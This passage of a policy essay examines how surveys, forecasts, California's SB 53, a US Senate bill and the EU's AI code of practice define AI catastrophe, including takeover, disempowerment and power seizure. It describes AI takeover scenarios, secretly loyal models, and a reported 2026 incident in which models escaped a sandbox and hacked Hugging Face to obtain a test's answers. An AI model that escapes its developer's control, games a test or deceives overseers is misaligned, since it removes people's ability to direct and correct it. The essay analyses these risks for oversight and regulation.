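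Nearly all respondents also answered the older question about "extremely bad" outcomes. In 2023 their mean answer was 9%, compared with 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment. Perhaps some respondents consider disempowerment likely but not extremely bad, which would be a sensible view of a comfortable life without influence. But on the older question, respondents also had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have lowered the figure for the worst one.

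Respondents must also have disagreed about what "similarly permanent and severe" covers. The takeover with survivors clearly qualifies. Slow displacement that leaves people comfortable is permanent, but many would not call it as severe as extinction. The seizure of power by a few leaves some members of the species in control, so a respondent who read the question literally might exclude it. Lasting suffering would count if the victims were powerless people, but not if they were digital minds in a civilisation that people still ran.

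The 2023 survey included a separate question related to power concentration. Of the respondents who rated a list of worrying scenarios, 73% thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. This figure can't be compared with the 5%, since people can be concerned about something because it is likely or because it would be terrible.

### Forecasts that count deaths, and one that went further

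Forecasting tournaments have usually avoided this ambiguity by counting deaths. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and had a separate question about extinction. The participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), the median expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts.

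These definitions make it fairly easy to decide whose forecast was right, but all four scenarios could happen without a forecast of catastrophe counting as correct. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up that the same organisers ran in April and May 2023 to find out more. They brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and argument.

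Their main question still left out most forms of disempowerment. It defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for a million years. The organisers had wanted something closer to Ord's definition but couldn't find a satisfactory test for an unrecoverable dystopia. One AI safety researcher later objected that these criteria covered only about a quarter of their own estimate of existential risk from AI, because an AI that took over would probably run a booming economy and keep some people alive.

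At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider group of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI unintentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.01% |
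| People use AI to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Misuse of AI causes very low well-being by 2100 | 2% | 4% |
| Any of the wider group, before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of the wider group, 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any of the wider group, 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any of the wider group, over the whole 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Medians of separate questions need not add up. The sceptics and the concerned participants differed by a factor of more than 160 on existential catastrophe by 2100, but they nearly agreed about the wider group of outcomes over a thousand years. Much of that agreement comes from the longer period, though the broader definition also matters. The sceptics thought very low well-being caused by misuse by 2100 was more than 60 times as likely as all three kinds of extinction together, while the concerned participants thought extinction was several times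 more likely than low well-being. So someone who dismisses extinction may still take seriously the risk that AI will make life miserable for most people.

Even the wider group leaves out people who are content but powerless, since they might rate their lives at 8 out of 10. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main influence on the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". If the typical concerned participant thought displacement more likely than not by 2045, but gave only a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, they must have thought there was a substantial chance that AI would be in charge without civilisation having collapsed.

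This question comes closer than any other in these studies to measuring disempowerment separately, but it is too broad. It includes worlds where people gladly handed decisions to AI advisers and could take them back, and some participants said they did not necessarily consider displacement bad. The groups were also tiny, and the concerned participants came largely through the project's funder and the effective altruism movement. The figures are useful for comparing how the same people answer different questions, but they don't represent expert opinion.

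### Surveys in 2026

Newer surveys have mostly copied the combined question. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked it of people attending a talk at Harvard in March 2026, and told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%. These people had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The speaker was Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of MIRI. The result is therefore better evidence about the audience and the talk than about the risk. People who had known little about the subject raised their answers the most, by 12 percentage points on average, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

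Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave the 2023 wording of the combined question to 241 language models in November 2026. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the middle 90% of researchers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk warns that the models are probably repeating their training data, which include the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The models' agreement therefore adds almost nothing to the human evidence.

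Kauk also made the models choose the most likely cause. They picked loss of control 88% of the time and competitive pressure, which covers firms automating work until people depend on AI, 10% of the time. They almost never picked malicious use, which included propaganda, censorship and surveillance. But each model chose one cause for extinction and disempowerment together, so even these answers don't show which outcome the choice refers to.

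A survey could easily separate the outcomes by asking each person for the combined probability and then having them divide it between extinction and survival without power. Another question could divide the survival share by whether AI systems or a few people end up in charge. Naming more outcomes might push the estimates up, as naming loss of control seems to have done, so a second random group should estimate each outcome without giving a total first. With samples as large as those of 2023, comparing the groups would show how much the wording affected the estimates.

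## California's frontier AI law and its casualty threshold

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines catastrophe by deaths, injuries and property damage. Companies subject to the law have to use that definition, while researchers answering a survey can decide for themselves whether a healthy but powerless population has suffered a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

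The law's thresholds, 50 people or $1 billion, are low for a catastrophe. The 2022 forecasting tournament counted only events that would kill about 800 million people. The conditions attached to the law's thresholds, more than the thresholds themselves, keep most forms of disempowerment outside the law.

### The definition in parts

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier developer will contribute materially to a certain kind of harm by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model. The definition has four parts.

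| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damaged or lost to a value above $1 billion |
| Event | The harm arises from a single incident |
| Conduct | In that incident, a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user |
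| Exclusions | Information that is publicly available elsewhere; lawful activity of the federal government; harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute |

In logical notation, a risk $R$ is catastrophic when

$$R = (D \lor M) \land I \land (W \lor U \lor E) \land \lnot X$$

$D$ is the casualty figure, $M$ the money figure, $I$ a single incident, $W$ help with weapons, $U$ an unsupervised crime, $E$ evasion of control and $X$ any of the exclusions. The symbols $\lor$, $\land$ and $\lnot$ mean "or", "and" and "not". Because "and" joins the four parts, a risk that fails any one of them does not count as catastrophic, however large the harm. Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to attack a power grid, approves every step, and causes $5 billion in damage. The damage is five times the threshold and comes from one incident, but a human supervised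 the attack and the model obeyed its user, so none of the listed conduct occurred.

"Property" includes intangible property, such as data or a patent, but a fall in the value of equity does not count. If an unsupervised AI hack costs a company $300 million in repairs and knocks $2 billion off its share price, only the $300 million counts. The statute does not define "serious injury", so it is unclear whether lasting psychological harm would qualify.

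### What depends on the definition

Nearly every duty in the law refers to this definition. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework, which the statute defines as protocols for managing catastrophic risks. They must describe how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what they do when a model crosses one, and how they use outside assessors. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of its catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

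SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects some employees who report it. Suppose a safety researcher discovers that someone has trained a model to secretly favour the chief executive. SB 53 protects the researcher for reporting this if they have reasonable cause to believe that it creates a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. Otherwise, the researcher would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

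A company can choose to include other risks in its framework. If it then ignored what it had written about them, the Attorney General could accuse it of failing to comply with its own framework. The company would presumably reply that the statute defines a framework as concerning only catastrophic risks.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds:

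- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

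The law does not define "loss of control", but developers must report one that injures even one person. If a model escaped and ran for a month on stolen servers without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report it as a loss of control. The developer might still have to report the escape as deception if the model had hidden what it was doing and the state accepted that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

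### The four scenarios

| Scenario | Countable harm | Single incident | Listed conduct | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover with survivors | Yes, as loss of property | Probably | Yes, evading control | Covered |
| Slow displacement | Probably not | No | No | Not covered |
| Seizure by a few | Perhaps, as loss of property | Probably | Usually not | Mostly not covered |
| Lasting suffering | Yes, if the victims are people | Doubtful | Only if AI acts on its own | Depends on the cause |

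A takeover in which hardly anyone dies is still a catastrophic risk under SB 53. AI systems that seize power plants, data centres and weapons have deprived the owners of far more than $1 billion in property and evaded their developers' control. The takeover qualifies because it is a very large theft. The law gives no weight to people permanently losing the ability to decide anything. A developer could also leave takeover out of its assessments if it sincerely considered the risk too remote to be foreseeable and material.

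Slow displacement fails on almost everything. Suppose that over six years employers in California replace 500,000 office workers, who earned $80,000 each, with AI. The lost wages come to

$$500{,}000 \times \$80{,}000 = \$40 \text{ billion a year}$$

This is forty times the threshold, but an employee doesn't normally own next year's wages, so losing them is not a loss of property. A lawyer might argue that some workers had fixed-term contracts and that a contractual right is intangible property. Even if a court agreed, the losses would still fall outside SB 53, because they came from thousands of separate decisions, none of which involved a model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or escaping. A legislator who wanted SB 53 to cover this loss would have to change its requirements for the harm, the event and the conduct.

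Whether a seizure of power is a catastrophe under SB 53 depends on what the AI model does as well as on how many people die. Suppose a general uses a frontier model to plan a coup and direct drones, officers approve each strike, and 60 people die in one night. More than 50 people have died in a single incident, but the coup is probably not a catastrophe under the law. It involves no chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the model does not evade anyone's control. The killings may be murder, but people supervise them. If an AI system killed the same 60 people without supervision, that would be a catastrophe under the law.

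Small changes to the story could alter this. If the general gave a single order and the drones chose their own targets, a court might find that the drones lacked meaningful human oversight. If the plotters had tricked the model into ignoring its developer's rules, a prosecutor could argue that it had evaded its developer's control even while obeying its user. The defence would answer that the plotters, not the model, had evaded that control. A secretly loyal model fits the definition better, because the ministry using it wrongly believes that it controls the model.

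If the president leads the coup, the exclusion for lawful federal activity could also cover some of the preparation. The coup itself is presumably unlawful, but buying autonomous weapons and putting loyal people in charge of them could both be legal. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract might override a duty to report.

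Whether lasting suffering counts under the law depends on who suffers and who is responsible. Torture is a serious injury, so a regime that tortured more than 50 people would meet the casualty threshold even if it kept them all alive. The threshold covers only people, so animals and digital minds would not count. An AI system that ran the torture unsupervised would be committing assault, which the law lists, but none of the listed conducts would apply if a human tyrant ran it with obedient AI. A permanent arrangement is also hard to describe as an incident, although the event that began it might be one.

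### How a court might read it differently

A court would probably require deaths, like property damage, to arise from a single incident involving one of the listed kinds of conduct. But the statute can be read another way. It gives the casualty figure, then the property figure, then the words "arising from a single incident", and lawyers have a rule of thumb that a qualifying phrase applies only to what comes just before it. On that reading, both requirements would apply only to property damage, and the coup would count after all. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis supports the first reading. It lists both harms and then says that "such harm" must arise from a single incident involving one of the kinds of conduct. California courts often consult such analyses when a text is ambiguous.

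The meaning of "single incident" is open to argument. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, juries considering different insurance policies disagreed about whether the destruction of the World Trade Center was one occurrence or two. A month of linked AI cyberattacks would raise the same problem.

The legislature also told courts to interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. That helps in borderline cases, such as the drones that choose their own targets, but not much with slow displacement, because the purposes in the law's opening findings concern hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Courts may get few chances to settle these questions, since private citizens cannot sue for the penalties.

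### How the text became narrower

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a broader category, "critical harm". Between that bill and two versions of SB 53, the casualty figure moved in the opposite direction from most of the other terms.

| | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", undefined | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 |
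| Money | $500 million in damage | $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, excluding equity value |
| Event | No general single-incident rule | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Human role in AI crimes | Limited oversight | Limited intervention | No meaningful oversight |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, with the model attacking or giving precise instructions | The model attacks or assists | The model attacks unsupervised |
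| Other grave harms | Yes, if of comparable severity | No | No |
| Lawful federal activity | Not excluded | Not excluded | Excluded |

Halving the casualty figure made the law cover smaller disasters, but the other changes excluded whole kinds of disaster. Deleting "scheme, or course of conduct" also gave future defendants a good argument that the legislature did not mean to cover a series of linked events. The July draft of SB 53 would not cover the coup that kills 60 people unless at least 41 more were seriously injured, and the final text would not cover it because it involves too much human supervision.

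SB 1047 would have given a prosecutor broader grounds for a case, because it also covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity to the weapons, cyberattacks and crimes it listed. That wording fairly easily covers a violent coup or a takeover by AI, but not slow displacement. Courts tend to read general words at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the listed items, and peaceful job loss is not much like any of them.

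Legislators also narrowed the list of reportable incidents. The July draft, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed at the time, covered any theft of model weights, harmful or not, and a loss of control that damaged only property. By September, both were reportable only if they involved death or injury. The committee listed this among the changes meant to address opponents' concerns, along with dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

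Lawmakers knew about the wider harms they left out of the definition. The same committee analysis discussed market concentration and job displacement, and quoted a warning that people who control powerful AI may use it "to suppress dissent". It called the potential implications for democracy and human rights profound.

### A loss of control that nobody had to report

An early and difficult case for the incident rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to a test of their hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

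Most people would call the hack a loss of control, but it injured nobody. At a hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, think this is less clear. They agree that only the deception category could apply, since the other three require actual harm. The models may have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, though it was not publicly known whether they had tried to hide this.

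The law excludes tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. They also object that a developer may have to know how dangerous an incident was before it has to report the information that would help others judge the danger.

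Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He may be right, since under that bill a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, could be a reportable incident even if no deception was involved. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that it did. By late August OpenAI was asking for a stronger law, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53.

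A completed takeover would meet SB 53's definition of catastrophe, but its early stages might well look like this hack, with models escaping and breaking into other systems without hurting anyone. In that case, the state would not be entitled to a report until losses passed $1 billion, and by then a report might be of little use.

### Other states and a broader federal bill

Arnold and Llerena report that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as SB 53 does, including the requirement that a loss of control cause death or bodily injury. A coup carried out with obedient AI or a slow loss of influence is therefore no more reportable in those states than in California.

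The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill, goes much further than SB 53. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on the day Newsom signed the California law. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and forbid them to deploy their systems unless they did. The department would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, scheming, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

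The bill has no casualty threshold. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes an AI system pursuing goals its designers did not intend, subverting a shutdown mechanism, or behaving contrary to its instructions. The Hugging Face hack would easily qualify. Read literally, the definition would also cover a chatbot that wrote 300 words when its operator had limited it to 200. Officials would have to decide which of a vast number of trivial failures to ignore, so the definition gives developers little guidance.

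The clause on civil liberties comes closest to the seizure scenario, because it does not require the AI to disobey anyone. But it joins the three kinds of erosion with "and", so a court could require all three. The erosion must also be part of an "incident", a word that does not easily fit slow displacement. It is also hard to see how the department would measure such a risk by testing a model. A test can show whether a model will help design a pathogen, but the model's effect on the labour market depends on how employers and governments use it.

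One provision could make a seizure of power easier. The department would have to develop options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Nationalization might stop a company's leaders from taking over, but it would put the most powerful AI under whoever runs the government. wtfvote.us' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a page tracking the bill, lists its referral to a Senate committee in September 2025 as the latest action. After the hack, two members of the House proposed a narrower AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), it would let the government order dangerous AI tools to be turned off quickly. That power would be useful against a rogue system but not against a president using AI to seize power.

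### The case for counting

The best argument for SB 53's definition is that it is practical to apply. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, and investigators can count and date sixty deaths. If the definition also covered Californians losing a significant share of their influence over the future, nobody could name the day that happened, so nobody could show that a company had reported it late. The Attorney General would also have to persuade a judge that the loss had happened and that a particular model had materially contributed to it.

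Companies also want to know in advance what they have to do. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that even the whistleblower rules in SB 53 were "inherently subjective" and needed a "brightline threshold". The three groups would surely have objected more strongly to a clause on disempowerment. A vague law can hurt the public too, because a company with good lawyers can decide that almost nothing falls under it.

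The third, political argument is that Newsom signed the narrow bill after vetoing the broad one. Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor on a meaningful law that Newsom would sign, and that he still thought it was strong. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that without it competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. But it is hard to know how much the narrow definition contributed to Newsom's decision to sign. SB 1047 would also have required audits and a shutdown capability. Newsom's veto message objected mainly to that bill's focus on the largest models and did not single out its catch-all for other grave harms. The committee had already passed a broader version of SB 53 by ten votes to none.

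The committee also gave a principled reason for listing particular kinds of conduct. It followed the advice of Newsom's expert working group to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. Weapons, unsupervised crime and escape from control all seem to count as marginal risks. But so does an army that no longer needs soldiers' consent, since search engines never made that possible. Marginal risk is therefore a good reason to leave out ordinary fraud or biased software, but not AI-enabled coups.

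Some of the law's limits exist because California is a state. It generally cannot regulate what the federal government lawfully does, so the federal exclusion may have made little practical difference. One law also doesn't have to cover everything. Legislators can address job losses through taxes and employment law, and a coup is already a crime. Relying on other laws works better for job losses than for coups, because criminal law deters only plotters who expect their coup to fail.

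*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends SB 53 as a first step that produces evidence for later laws. The co-authors include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group, so they are partly defending their own approach. They accept that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated. But the statute's annual review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Officials have no duty to reconsider what counts as a catastrophe, and changing that would take a new law.

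These arguments justify a numerical threshold where the state has to prove that something happened. They are much weaker for the frameworks, in which a company only has to describe how it approaches a risk. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that incident reports can cover a wider range of harms where the duty is light, and that legislators can save narrow definitions for more onerous disclosures. SB 1047 combined its vague catch-all with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, so a disputed phrase could have kept a company from releasing a model. SB 53 mostly requires paperwork, so some vagueness would have been acceptable.

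California could keep the casualty threshold for incidents and also require developers to explain in their frameworks how they would detect and prevent the use of their models to seize power. The Attorney General would only have to check whether a company had published an explanation and followed it, without proving that anyone had lost influence. The European Union's code of practice already describes its main risks without a casualty figure. The requirement would do little about slow displacement, which no single developer can prevent, but it would make companies look for secret loyalties before anyone had died.

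## The European Union's code of practice

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines the risks from the most capable AI models without using a casualty figure or a sum of money. Since July 2025, companies have been able to comply with the Act's rules on these risks by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code's Safety and Security chapter must assess four risks for every model it covers. They must also look for further risks, and the chapter gives "concentration of power" as an example. California's definition has nothing comparable. However, companies that sign the chapter still have several ways to avoid studying concentration of power.

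### The definition in the AI Act

The AI Act, as quoted in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of December 2024, defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from a model's developer to the firms that build products on the model and then to their customers.

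"Society as a whole" is broad enough to include people who are healthy but powerless. The words "specific to" narrow the definition by tying it to high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the code, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants. The code adds no obligations to those in the Act. Signing gives a company a simple way to show that it is complying, which it would otherwise have to show by other means. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

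### Four compulsory risks and a search for others

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text. The four risks that a company must always assess are:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control of a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of important decision-makers

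For each of these risks, the company writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm is. It also defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must withhold the model or add safeguards, then assess the risk again.

The search for other risks follows Measure 2.1. A company first lists the risks that could stem from its model and might be systemic. It must draw on a set of examples that includes threats to democratic processes, economic security, privacy and non-human welfare, as well as concentration of power. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk on its list, and uses this analysis to decide which ones really are systemic. Three characteristics are essential, and all of them come from the Act's definition. If $F$ is the set of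 four compulsory risks and $L$ is the company's own list, the company ends up assessing

$$I = F \cup \{\, r \in L : K(r) \land M(r) \land V(r) \,\}$$

Here $K$ means that a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, $M$ that it has a significant impact on the EU market, and $V$ that this impact can spread at scale along the value chain. The four risks in $F$ don't have to pass these tests again.

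### Where a company could drop concentration of power

A company could leave concentration of power off its list of risks by arguing that its model could not contribute to it. That argument would be hard to defend for a model that does the work of officials and soldiers, because the company has to draw on an example that names the risk. The company could more easily list the risk and then find that the risk lacks an essential characteristic.

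The company's best argument is that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Dictators have ruled without AI, and a secret police force can read people's messages with a fairly weak model. The counterargument is that earlier dictators needed officials and soldiers, and only very capable models could replace them. But the code lists a looser test, whether a risk increases with capability, as only a contributing characteristic, which suggests that "specific" means something stricter.

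The comparison with the most advanced models also changes over time. Suppose that in 2028 one model becomes the first that could run a ministry without its officials. The danger is then specific to the most advanced capabilities. If dozens of cheaper models can do the same by 2030, a company could argue that the danger is no longer specific to those capabilities, even though many more would-be dictators could exploit it.

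The market test is easier to pass. A coup in a large European country or the United States would affect the EU market. A company might reasonably say that a coup in a small country on another continent would not.

The value chain requirement is a bigger obstacle. A secretly loyal model sold to many governments fits it well, because every buyer gets the flaw. The code also covers a company's own use of its models, but if a chief executive plans a coup with an unreleased model, it is hard to see what would spread along the value chain. The test therefore works worst for seizures of power that depend on exclusive access. The Act also exempts AI systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the developer of a general-purpose model might have duties that the maker of a drone system built on it does not.

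A company that drops the risk still has to describe its process for identifying risks in a confidential report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Officials could then ask why the company was not concerned about concentration of power when its model can run a ministry. Independent evaluators are less likely to ask this. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, complained in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that outside assessors had to examine only the risks a company had chosen. The final text still ties outside evaluations to the risks the company has identified.

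If a company instead keeps the risk, it has nearly the same duties as for the four compulsory risks, except that it may use other criteria if measurable levels of capability don't suit the risk. It could test whether the model will help an official cancel an election, search the model for hidden loyalties, and count how many people would have to agree before anyone could retrain it. These tests are less mature than tests of hacking ability, but a company could start them now.

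### Speed and irreversibility

Six other characteristics can strengthen the case that a risk is systemic. None of them is essential, and the code has no rule about how many a risk needs.

| Contributing characteristic | Slow displacement | Seizure by a few |
|---|---|---|
| Increases with capability | Yes | Yes |
| Increases with the model's reach | Yes | Not if it depends on exclusive access |
| Can happen rapidly | No | Yes |
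| Can set off further risks | Yes | Yes |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Yes | Yes |
| A few actors or events can cause it | No | Yes |

Speed is a sensible criterion for most disasters, because a fast one leaves no time to respond. But slow displacement would also weaken people's ability to respond. The first draft of the code, from November 2024, treated speed more neutrally. It described risks as gradual, sudden or continuously changing, and allowed for risks with no clear actor behind them. The second draft replaced this with "high velocity" as a reason to treat a risk as systemic.

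The code considers irreversibility, which favours including slow displacement. This is a real improvement on California's law, which ignores irreversibility. The drafters also sensibly count changes that would take extraordinary effort to undo, so a company doesn't have to prove that a change will last forever. But irreversibility is only one consideration, and a permanent loss of influence is still excluded if the company decides that it isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities.

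### Control of a model and control of a society

The code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is very broad in one respect, because a model that resists shutdown counts even if nobody gets hurt. Earlier drafts referred to threats to public safety or other large-scale harm, but the final wording does not. Unlike the code's definition, the *International AI Safety Report*'s requires that there be no clear path to regaining control.

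The definition is also narrower because it covers only losing control of a model. A bank might run on forty AI models and be able to switch off any one of them within a minute. Its managers would have to replace that model with another, since neither they nor their competitors still have staff who can do the work. An assessor would find no loss of control, because the bank controls each of its models. If every employer and ministry were in this position, people couldn't do without AI, even though they could shut down any single model.

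Which humans are in control also matters. If drones obey a general leading a coup, humans are directing them reliably. A secretly loyal model is harder to classify, because a plotter can direct it but the ministry that bought it can't. The third draft listed "intentional modifications" among the ways loss of control could arise, which would have covered tampering with a model's training. The final text leaves this out, although an assessor could still treat secret loyalty as misalignment with the ministry's intentions.

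A different part of the code offers some protection against secret loyalties. Companies must protect their models against insiders, and the glossary lists senior management as an example. They must also check training data for signs of tampering. These rules are useful, but they deal mainly with theft and unauthorised access. They would do less to stop a chief executive who is authorised to change the model and who chooses who does the checking.

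### The four scenarios

| Scenario | Compulsory assessment | Optional assessment | Duty to report incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover with survivors | Yes, as loss of control | Not needed | Yes |
| Slow displacement | No | Possible but unlikely | Probably not |
| Seizure by a few | Only some of the methods | Yes, if it passes the three tests | Yes, if it causes a listed harm |
| Lasting suffering | Only if it involves one of the four risks | Possible | Yes, if people are seriously harmed |

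The code covers a takeover with survivors better than California's law does. The scenario falls under the code because humans have lost the ability to direct the models, regardless of how many power plants the models took. Companies must also consider models colluding with one another as a source of risk, which is how the takeover happens in the scenario.

Slow displacement threatens economic security and democratic processes, which are both among the code's examples. Under the code's preamble, companies should extrapolate from current adoption rates when they identify risks. But each company assesses its own models. If ten developers each sell a model that replaces 2% of a country's office workers, together they replace a fifth. Each developer can truthfully report that its own model had a small effect that employers could reverse, but the permanent loss comes from the total, which no single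 company has to assess.

The compulsory risks partly cover a seizure of power if the plotters use certain methods. In the story of Apex AI, the company's systems controlled what the other members of a national council saw. That is manipulation of important decision-makers, so a developer would have to assess it. Hacking a rival army would count as cyber offence. If the plotters give orders to obedient drones, only the optional route would cover the seizure.

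This code is more likely to cover lasting suffering than California's law is, because it includes non-human welfare as one of its examples of risks. A company could consider animals, and perhaps digital minds, under that heading. It would still have to show a significant impact on the EU market, which is an odd test for a future in which many digital minds suffer.

The code also requires companies to report a much wider range of incidents than California does. A company has ten days to report a death that its model directly or indirectly caused, and fifteen days to report serious harm to health or property, or breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. SB 53 probably would not cover the coup in which supervised drones kill 60 people. Under the code, one death is enough to require a report, though it would probably arrive after the coup was over. The code is more useful for warning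 signs, because companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt.

### How the list changed

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory risks | Six | Five | Four | Four |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |
| Other risks | Companies may identify them | Companies must consider them | Companies must select them if foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | Companies must follow the identification process |
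| Human agency | An example | An example | Gone | Gone |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Absent | An example |

The sixth risk in the first draft, the use of AI to automate AI research, became part of loss of control. Removing discrimination was more controversial. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, the experts who chaired the drafting, wrote in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that some of the risks they had left out were serious, but that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws, such as those on data protection, online platforms and digital markets, dealt with them better. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports another reason, that a developer can't know everything its customers will do with a model, so the customers should be responsible for uses that infringe rights.

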